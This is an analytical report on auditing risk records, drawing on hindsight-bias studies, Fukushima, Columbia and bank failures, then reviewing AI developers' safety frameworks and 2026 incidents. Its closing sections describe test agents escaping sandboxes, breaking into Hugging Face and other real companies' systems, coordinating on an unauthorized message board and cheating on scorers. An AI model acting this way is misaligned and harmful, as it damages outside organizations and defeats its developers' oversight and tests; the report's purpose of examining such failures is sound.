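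Estimators can also compare the wrong places. Many seismologists thought that magnitude 9 earthquakes occurred where young plates meet, as off Chile and Alaska, so they did not count the earthquakes there as evidence about the Japan Trench.

After 2002, the Society of Civil Engineers used a logic tree, a calculation that gives each competing theory a weight. One branch assumed a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and another assumed it could happen only in particular places. Weighting both theories was better than adopting one and ignoring the other, but the result depends heavily on the weights, which are expert judgments.

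Suppose the first branch puts the chance of a dangerous tsunami at 1 in 1,000 a year and the second at 1 in 100,000. If the first has a weight of 10%, the combined chance is about 1 in 9,200 a year. If it has a weight of 50%, the combined chance is about 1 in 2,000, even though the evidence about the sea floor is the same. An auditor should ask for the result of each branch, because the average can hide a serious disagreement. She should also ask what every expert has ruled out, because no weighting would have warned TEPCO of a magnitude 9 earthquake if no branch included one.

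For scenarios outside the record, the auditor can choose the size of the event based on the organization's weakest point, as she did when she asked how long Northern Rock could survive without borrowing. At Fukushima Daiichi, she would have asked about water just above 10 meters, the height of the ground around the reactors. This partly answers Kondo's objection, because the auditor needs only a wave high enough to defeat the existing protection, not the worst one imaginable.

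Managers can still dismiss such a scenario, as UBS's staff did with harsher stress assumptions. It helps to state beside it the upper limit that a record with no such event puts on its probability. TEPCO's engineers could have written that four centuries of records did not rule out a 26% chance of a great tsunami during the plant's life. Anyone who thought the risk was much smaller would then have had to produce the evidence.

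## Hindsight and the choice of cases

Knowing that a great tsunami struck Fukushima in 2011 makes the old warnings look clearer than they did in 2008. The disaster is also why people check the historical record there, since few people reconstruct the risk tables of plants that had no accident. The earlier cases have both problems. Investigators who know the outcome tend to judge the decisions before it too harshly, and readers who see only disasters can't tell which of the faults they find were just as common in organizations that had no disaster.

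### What knowing the outcome does to a judgment

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) describes an experiment in which Israeli students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence saying which outcome had occurred. This sentence was false for three of the four groups.

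Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four possible outcomes each. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. This was also true of false outcomes, so the students can't have been relying on half-remembered history.

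Beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one version of the experiment, students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. An investigator who knows that foam destroyed Columbia will similarly give more weight to a slide about foam than a manager who read it among dozens of others.

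Fischhoff pointed out that some of the change could be reasonable, since people can learn something about similar events from an outcome. But in a second experiment he told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they overestimated how much they would have known. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he calls this a form of overconfidence that can make the past seem unsurprising and leave people badly prepared for the future.

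Later research suggests that hindsight bias is real but usually modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which is about the same size. With a difference this size, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing made no difference.

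Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. One of the failures, the preprint *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant effect. Pooling all its comparisons gave a difference of only 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, also looked at symptoms of depression, and its summary is worded almost the same as the preprint's, so the two may share data.

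Hindsight bias affects how likely people think an event seemed beforehand. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out, and people can do this even when they know the exact probability. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. They had the same information as the physician, so the patient's death was not evidence about the quality of the decision.

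Each student had rated both versions of the case, and many said they remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people only one version and found a larger gap. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Even the 44 participants who said outcomes should not affect the rating showed the bias, though that is a small group.

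### The same flood, before and after

In the experiment closest to an auditor's work, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*) had 76 Stanford students listen to testimony about whether the city of Duluth should pay an operator to watch a new drawbridge in winter, when ice and debris might pile up under it and flood the riverbank. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the expense made sense only if the annual chance of a flood was above 10%.

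One group heard the evidence as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. Another heard almost identical evidence as a jury, in a case where the city had declined to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told the jurors to consider only what the city could have known at the time. For a third group, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked the jurors to think of ways events could have turned out differently.

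| Group | Thought the city should have an operator |
|---|---|
| Planning committee, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Jury, after a flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Jury warned about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The difference is larger than the meta-analyses would suggest, perhaps because the students had to decide whether the probability was above or below a 10% threshold. Their two most common estimates were 5% and 15%, so a modest shift in probability could change many verdicts. Risk registers also have thresholds, and an auditor who asks whether a score "should have been" 15 instead of 12 faces the same kind of judgment as the jurors.

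Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged that the committee might have been the biased group, because people may underestimate dangers they have never seen. But the testimony gives the committee some support, since the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years and had never risen as high as the new bridge. The study is also limited by its small size and its use of students who judged alone.

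Professional training doesn't seem to remove hindsight bias. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a negligence case but told only some of them the outcome, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. The judges who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. But there was no significant difference between the groups when they were asked whether harm of some general kind had been foreseeable. That is a reason to be careful with narrow descriptions of a disaster, which tend to include details learned afterwards.

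### Five foam losses on one orbiter

After Columbia's loss, investigators found that the left bipod ramp had shed foam on seven flights, five of them Columbia's. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board debated this at length. At first it looked like an improbable coincidence that would have led the investigators to fault NASA for poor trend analysis and a lack of curiosity.

Before the Challenger accident, only Challenger and Columbia carried cameras that photographed the tank after it separated. Over the whole program, the ramp was visible in pictures from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights, but from only 14 of Discovery's 30 and 14 of Atlantis's 26. The Board concluded that the pattern was "probably" a sampling bias.

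These calculations support the word "probably". If seven losses had fallen at random on the shuttle's 113 flights, Columbia would have had five or more of them about 1% of the time. If losses could be seen only on the 73 flights with pictures, the chance rises to about 5%, using the Board's count of those flights for each orbiter. The seven also include the loss on Columbia's last flight, which prompted the search for the others. Without it, the chance that Columbia would have at least four of the other six is about 10%. Differences in camera coverage therefore explain much of the pattern, and chance could plausibly explain the rest.

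NASA's managers could not have seen this pattern before the accident. They knew of four foam losses, two of them on Columbia. The accident added another, and a search of old pictures that the Board had NASA carry out found two more, both from Columbia, which brought the count to five of seven. An inquiry that looked only at that final count would have blamed managers for missing a trend in data nobody had yet assembled.

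The search did expose a real fault, because NASA's film review had missed those two losses even though NASA had pictures of them. The investigators rightly criticized the review for that.

### Japanese courts on foreseeability

Since 2019, Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's managers could have foreseen the tsunami and what they should have done about it. The judges had much the same evidence, including the government's 2002 earthquake evaluation and the 2008 calculation of a 15.7-meter tsunami.

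| Date | Court and case | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court, criminal trial of three former executives | Acquitted | The 2002 evaluation was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant down |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court, claims by evacuees against the state | State not liable | A seawall based on the 2008 estimate would probably not have prevented the accident |
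| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court, suit by TEPCO shareholders | Four former executives owed the company about ¥13.3 trillion | The evaluation was reliable enough to require action, and watertight rooms could have prevented the worst |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court, criminal appeal | Acquittals upheld | The executives could not have foreseen such a tsunami well enough to have a duty to stop the reactors |
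| March 2025 | Supreme Court, criminal appeal | Acquittals of two executives final; the third had died | They had no reason to recognize a realistic possibility of a tsunami above 10 meters |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court, shareholders' appeal | Award overturned | The evaluation gave the executives insufficient grounds to foresee the tsunami |

The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court after the ruling of June 2025.

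Hindsight alone can't explain these differences, because every judge knew what had happened in 2011 and some still ruled in the executives' favor. The rulings differed partly because the courts considered different actions. The criminal court treated a shutdown as the only sure way of preventing the accident in time. The district court in the shareholders' case accepted the decision to ask the Society of Civil Engineers for a study as defensible, but faulted the executives for leaving the plant without interim protection.

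An American negligence rule makes the difference easier to see, although the Japanese courts did not apply it. Under this rule, which Kamin and Rachlinski attribute to Judge Learned Hand, a person is liable for failing to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. With the invented figures from the seawall example, watertight doors cost ¥1 billion and halve a ¥10 trillion loss, so they pay for themselves in a year if the chance of the tsunami is above 1 in 5,000. A year's shutdown that costs ¥100 billion and prevents the entire loss is worth its cost only if the chance is above 1 in 100.

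The sand deposits near Sendai suggest a rate of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which falls between the two thresholds. Someone who accepted that rate could reasonably call the tsunami foreseeable enough to require doors but not a shutdown. An auditor who reports that a danger was "foreseeable" should therefore always name the action it would have justified.

Japan's Supreme Court used hindsight in the defendant's favor in its 2022 ruling on the state's liability. The 2011 tsunami was larger than the one TEPCO had calculated and came over parts of the site that the planned wall might not have protected. These facts matter for whether the state caused the damage, but they do not show that leaving the plant unprotected was a good decision in 2008.

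### How much a warning sign tells an auditor

Even an investigator with no hindsight bias would have trouble learning from disasters alone. Baron and Hershey noted that people seldom set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. As a result, there are extensive records on the shuttle flight that ended in disaster, but very few on how managers made decisions about flights that landed safely.

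Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 organizations of some kind suffer a disaster in a given year. Suppose also that inquiries into the failures find the same warning sign, say an overdue risk register, in 90% of them. That sounds like a strong result. But if the sign is also present in 60% of the organizations that had no disaster, the count looks like this:

| | Disaster | No disaster | Chance of disaster |
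|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue register | 9 | 5,994 | 0.15% |
| Register up to date | 1 | 3,996 | 0.025% |
| All organizations | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |

An overdue register is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 times as common among organizations that suffer a disaster as among those that don't. By Bayes' theorem, finding one raises the chance of disaster by about half, from 0.1% to 0.15%. An auditor who predicted disaster wherever she found an overdue register would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

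An overdue register is some evidence of risk, since organizations with an up-to-date register have a sixth of the risk of the others. That doesn't prove that updating the register reduces risk, because careful organizations may update their registers and also avoid disasters for other reasons. If only 1% of sound organizations had overdue registers, instead of 60%, finding one would raise the chance of a disaster to about 8%, and the board should hear about it that day. An inquiry that looks only at failures can't measure how common overdue registers are among sound organizations.

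Two of the cases give rough evidence about that figure. Staff in BP's Gulf drilling unit often left major hazards out of their registers, and most of the wells with such registers did not blow out. NASA flew with 3,233 waivers for critical items and lost two orbiters in 113 flights. Both faults were therefore common when no disaster followed. An auditor can still object to them, because a register without safety entries doesn't serve its purpose even if the well never leaks, but she can't present them as signs that a disaster is near.

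### Organizations that came through

Comparisons with organizations that faced the same event and survived help fill the gap. Tohoku Electric Power's Onagawa nuclear plant, north of Fukushima, was closer to the source of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi was. The tsunami at Onagawa reached about 13 meters. The company's original design estimate for a tsunami was only around 3 meters, but it had built the plant about 14.8 meters above sea level, and the reactors shut down safely.

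Onagawa shows that a Japanese utility could choose a site with a wide margin above its own tsunami estimate. But the plant stands on a coast with a long history of very high tsunamis, so its engineers had stronger reasons for caution than TEPCO's did. The margin was also smaller than it looks, because the earthquake lowered the ground by about a meter before the water arrived.

Tokai Daini, a plant south of Fukushima run by the Japan Atomic Power Company, is a closer match in time. After the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007, the company began raising the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 meters. The work was not quite finished when the 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 meters there. Water got into one part of the pump area and disabled one of the three emergency generators, but the other two kept the cooling systems going.

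Tokai Daini's operator acted within four years on an estimate that might have been wrong, which weakens any claim that an operator had to wait for scientific agreement. The example doesn't show what TEPCO should have built, because a wall 1.2 meters higher would not have protected Fukushima Daiichi. Tokai Daini was also lucky, since a wave 80 centimeters higher might have caused an accident there too.

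For banks, the best comparison is *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence*, published in March 2008 by the Senior Supervisors Group, a body of financial regulators from five countries. It compared eleven large banks and securities firms, some of which had avoided heavy losses. The more successful firms shared information across departments, and some had identified the mortgage danger as early as mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to reduce it. They formed their own views of what complex securities were worth instead of relying on credit ratings, and they charged their trading desks more realistically for using the firm's balance sheet. Their managers also looked at several measures of risk, not only VaR.

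These points closely match what went wrong at UBS, and they are better evidence than the UBS case alone because the group also examined successful firms. But it examined only eleven firms, and the supervisors already knew which ones had lost money when they did the interviews. A manager at a successful firm will probably describe its meetings as open, and an interviewer will probably believe him. The comparison also stops at the end of 2007, before the worst of the crisis. And the group included regulators who had missed the danger and so had some reason to look for the causes inside the banks.

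### Guarding against both errors

Warning people to be fair does little, as the third group in the drawbridge experiment showed. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń tried three other methods in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. Asking people to estimate the probability before they learned the outcome helped somewhat, and so did having them consider other outcomes. An expert's statement of how likely the harm had been beforehand worked best.

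An auditor can look for a probability that somebody wrote down before the event. For the shuttle's heat shield tiles, a 1990 estimate put the chance of losing an orbiter to debris at 1 in 2,500 per flight. She should judge the managers against that number unless she finds a reason to reject it that was also available at the time. If no such estimate exists, she can ask an outside specialist to make one from documents dated before the cutoff.

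She should also write out the evidence that pointed the other way. Kamin and Rachlinski noted that earlier studies had reduced the bias by making people list reasons for other outcomes, while their own jurors were asked only to imagine them. At NASA the list would include more than a hundred safe landings, the light weight of foam and the expert's opinion that only tiles would be damaged. If the case against the managers is still convincing beside that list, it doesn't depend on knowing how the flight ended.

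The most thorough protection against hindsight is a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome. Palo Alto University describes a proposal to give expert witnesses in malpractice cases only what the defendant knew, but acknowledges that this is impossible for famous cases. Any reviewer would recognize the case of a space shuttle with loose foam, for example. The method could work for obscure failures, such as the collapse of a small lender, if someone removes the names and dates first.

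A blind review can test the checks. An organizer would collect the registers of six organizations that failed and group each with the registers of three similar organizations that didn't, matched by size, business and year before anyone reads them. A reviewer would then pick the worst register in each group of four. A reviewer who guessed would usually find one or two of the six failures and would have less than a 4% chance of finding at least four, so finding four or more would be good evidence that registers contain warning signs. Sound organizations rarely hand their registers to strangers, so a regulator or an insurer would probably have to run the test.

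Until someone does, the lessons from these cases have unequal support.

| Lesson | Support beyond the disaster itself | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Add cheap protection while a study continues | Tokai Daini acted on a new estimate; the cost comparison needs no hindsight | Good |
| Show managers the whole exposure, and don't rely on one measure | The more successful banks of 2007 did this | Fairly good |
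| Ask for the evidence behind an accepted risk | NASA's own definitions required it | Good as a standard, weak for predicting accidents |
| File a hazard under the harm it can do | BP's company standard on safety required it; the same fault was common at wells that didn't blow out | Good as a standard, weak for predicting accidents |
| Describe scenarios precisely enough to calculate from | The logic is sound, but there is no comparison with banks or governments that did it | Untested |

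## What AI developers record about risk and how far the lessons carry over

TEPCO's risk table and UBS's internal limits became public only after the losses. AI developers publish part of their risk records while their models are still in use, so an auditor can look for the same faults before anything goes wrong.

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, a policy that states which severe risks a developer tracks, the thresholds it sets, and the safeguards it uses. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by AI policy researchers at GovAI.

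### Thresholds in place of scores

Most frameworks rate what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, reaching a "High" or "Critical" threshold calls for stronger safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, given suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction.

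A risk entry that describes only what a model can do leaves out how the harm would happen. The harm could come from a criminal who pays for access, a thief who steals the model, or the model itself during a test, and each needs a different treatment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds in version 3.4. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and one concerns AI that automates research. Since version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, Anthropic has also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The Risk Reports are the closest of these documents to a full risk register.

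| Register field | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's policy and Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Thresholds in three areas | Four thresholds, plus the threat models in each report |
| Likelihood | No probability scale | No probability scale |
| Impact | One minimum level, "severe harm" | One minimum level, "catastrophic" harm |
| Owner | Senior leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
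| Treatment | Safeguards for High and Critical models | Safeguards in place for each model |
| Residual risk | Judged when leaders decide whether safeguards suffice | Stated for each threat model |
| Review | With each major launch | Every three to six months |

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Every risk it tracks meets that definition, so a register's impact field can't be used to rank them. Without a likelihood estimate, a board also can't tell whether a risk has doubled since last year. Anthropic described its new reports as quantifying risk, but its policy sets no scale for measuring it.

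Anthropic's rules on risk acceptance are stricter than NASA's practice was. Each report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy also separates absolute risk from marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's models add to that already posed by other developers' models. As with gross and net exposure at UBS, a company can truthfully report a small marginal risk in an industry whose total risk is large. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that marginal risk is small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Otherwise they receive it after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it.

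Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds, called critical capability levels. Its September 2025 version added harmful manipulation and extended the framework to models that might resist human control. Before releasing a model that reaches certain levels, the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

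Developers also keep something like the British officials' list of scenarios under review. OpenAI's "Research Categories" are areas that could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking, such as a model undermining its own safeguards. In its first framework, OpenAI also promised a workstream to look for "unknown unknowns". An auditor should ask what that workstream has found, because an outsider can't tell whether a tracked category is empty because the search found nothing or because nobody searched.

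System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain much of the test evidence. They are a poor substitute for a risk register because they describe a model around its release, and how dangerous it is may depend on tools or access it gets later.

Less is known about the internal records. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to structured processes for identifying risks and developing scenarios, which may contain the detail that its thresholds lack. Anthropic gives unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Neither company has made public whether it also keeps an ordinary register, with a named owner and a due date for each entry.

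### What an auditor may see

The new laws mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to TensorFeed. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which California's law does not require. In Washington, some legislators have proposed independent security audits.

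Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers document their risks for EU officials to review, as CIO Dive explains. A template from the AI evaluation group METR (2025), which draws mainly on the code, has separate headings for identifying risks, analyzing them and deciding whether to accept them. An auditor could match these headings to a register fairly easily. But neither the code nor the California law gives a private auditor the right to read a developer's internal records.

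State officials can demand documents, though they may not get them quickly. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its AI agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has yet tested the allegation.

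For now, outsiders get their closest view of an AI developer's work through agreements with the developer. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four organizations would assess its work from inside the company. METR will examine monitoring and alignment (whether models act as their developers intend). Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. Assessors may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

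OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

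The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The lack of access to messages is the more serious gap for anyone auditing a risk record. At TEPCO, an auditor who had every tsunami calculation but no access to the engineers would have missed how hard they found it to reach senior managers.

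### The argument for applying the lessons

The case for reading AI developers' records with the same suspicion as BP's or TEPCO's depends on three premises: the people who judge the risk stand to gain from going ahead, they can change the thresholds, and warnings can stay within the team that noticed them. If all three hold, the records will probably understate the danger, even if nobody lies.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the company earns money by releasing models, so they have an incentive to find it adequate. But incentives don't settle every decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing internal training and holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence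 to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its September pause hurt it competitively. UBS's mortgage desk, by comparison, kept buying. The pauses followed a public attack, though, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI would act on a warning that only its own staff knew about.

There is also good evidence that thresholds and commitments change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it declines to do unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

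GovAI's researchers thought it better, on balance, to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments nobody would follow in practice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, because a promise the company would have broken under pressure was already weaker than it seemed, but the people who relied on it could not have known that.

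Smaller changes to a safety policy are easier to judge. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days past its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied one of its security standards to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard had to cover. Either change may have been sensible, but an auditor would ask what Anthropic had learned about the danger since the previous version. She would have asked NASA the same question when its managers gave the foam loss of October 2002 a less serious classification. The changes are easier to trace at Anthropic than they were at NASA, because Anthropic publishes its old versions and marks many of the changes.

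The premise about isolated warnings has the least support, because it concerns conversations that outsiders can't see. California alleges that in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped their test environment. If the court case produces internal messages, they may show who saw those signs. Anthropic has partial protections, including anonymous reporting of noncompliance and quarterly updates to its board about those reports. These channels suit an employee who thinks the company has broken its policy better than an engineer who has an odd result and doesn't yet know what it means. The engineer's position is closer to that of the UBS auditors who mentioned that AAA tranches could erode suddenly.

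### The argument against

There is almost no record of losses from AI, and no system has yet caused harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, partly because no class of past events is similar enough to supply a rate. Any figure would be mostly guesswork, so auditors have good reason not to treat a missing probability as negligence.

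The same shortage also makes a record without catastrophes less reassuring. By the calculation applied earlier to tsunamis and foam, three years without a catastrophe are consistent with a risk as high as 63% a year. The true risk is surely far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from something other than this record. Checking risk scores against past losses is therefore of little use for AI developers, but auditors can still demand evidence for the risks that developers accept.

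**The systems change within months.** Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. A Risk Report can describe the company as it was 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months later, so readers may be relying on a seven-month-old description. Anthropic narrows this gap by publishing extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model. BP's failure to revisit its register is more relevant when systems change this fast, because an unrevised entry goes out of date sooner.

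TEPCO's seawall would have taken years to build, but AI developers can reduce some risks faster, which weakens the comparison. OpenAI has already stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training, and a developer can withdraw a model that customers reach only through its servers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, treats misuse of such models as a relatively low-stakes problem because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger. That reasoning doesn't apply to a stolen model, and it may not apply to an attack that succeeds on the first attempt.

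**Developers and researchers disagree about which harms belong in risk frameworks.** *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the old Critical threshold had described content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. OpenAI (2026) then included manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements.

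Everyone at BP knew that blowouts kill people, so its auditor could call a missing safety entry a fault. An auditor of OpenAI can't be as confident that leaving out manipulation is a fault, but she can ask why one of the company's documents covers the risk and another doesn't, and whether anything would require OpenAI to change a model that performed badly on manipulation.

The strongest objection to the comparison with Fukushima is that AI developers can run deliberate tests. TEPCO's engineers couldn't produce a tsunami to see what it would do, but OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape their test environments and reach the internet. If 300 independent attempts produced no escape, that would support a rate below about 1% per attempt. Supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 such attempts, which is feasible with software. A coastal engineer would need 300,000 years of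 records to support the same annual rate.

The calculation fails if the attempts share a weakness. A thousand agents that all overlook the same flaw give little more evidence than one, and if one agent finds the flaw and tells the others, all thousand can escape together. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way outside them. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, which foam and seawater cannot do. In 2024 it disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out one of its research thresholds required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

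Outside reviewers have trouble with the evidence too. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues, but doubts that such documents can yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability. Transluce's six-week pilot should check the company's tests more directly. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high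 score without doing the task as intended. If the tests miss much of that behavior, a clean result will be little better evidence of safety than one of the shuttle's safe landings was.

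## The agent incidents of 2026 against the developers' earlier risk documents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. Both companies had already published documents about their models' risks, so an auditor can compare those documents with the incidents, as investigators compared BP's register with the blowout.

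### What the models did

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which work through a task on a computer without step-by-step instructions, and kept them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection. The agents escaped, and OpenAI reported that between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. They were looking for the answers to their test. A research model that OpenAI had never planned to release was responsible for most of the activity.

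METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk, sent three investigators to OpenAI. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had been using an unauthorized message board. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that those days of work gained them nothing, because the scorer never ran the check they were trying to pass.

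After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records and found three incidents, the earliest in April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Irregular, an outside company, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

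In one incident, a model got into a real company's database because the fictional target had the same name. The database held several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

### What OpenAI had written before July

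The scenario to look for in the risk documents is a model that leaves its test environment and breaks into another organization's systems. A sensible cutoff for OpenAI's documents is July 7, when the company restarted its security tests after an outage. Two relevant documents were public by then.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 15, 2025, warned in its entry for models with a High cybersecurity rating that models able to get around sandboxing or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". That is close to what happened in July 2026, but the entry described the harm as a loss of OpenAI's own oversight. BP's engineers had similarly listed a loss of well control as a cost risk.

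OpenAI's High rating required safeguards against a misaligned model only in "large-scale internal deployment", and only a few staff used the research model. A Critical rating also required safeguards during development, but OpenAI did not give any model that rating until September.

OpenAI runs security tests partly to find out how capable a model is, and it uses the result to decide which safeguards the model needs. In July the agents did their damage during the test, before its result could guide the choice of safeguards. Any developer using this arrangement would face the same problem, and the only solution is to choose safeguards for the test itself by guessing how capable the model is. OpenAI could have assumed that the new model would be at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model of comparable scale.

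The Frontier Governance Framework, which was public by late May 2026, came closer to describing the scenario. Under "loss of control", OpenAI included "autonomous conduct that, if conducted by a human, would constitute a crime", such as theft. Copying private code arguably qualifies. But OpenAI described most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", and it applied the process to models in internal use only "in some cases".

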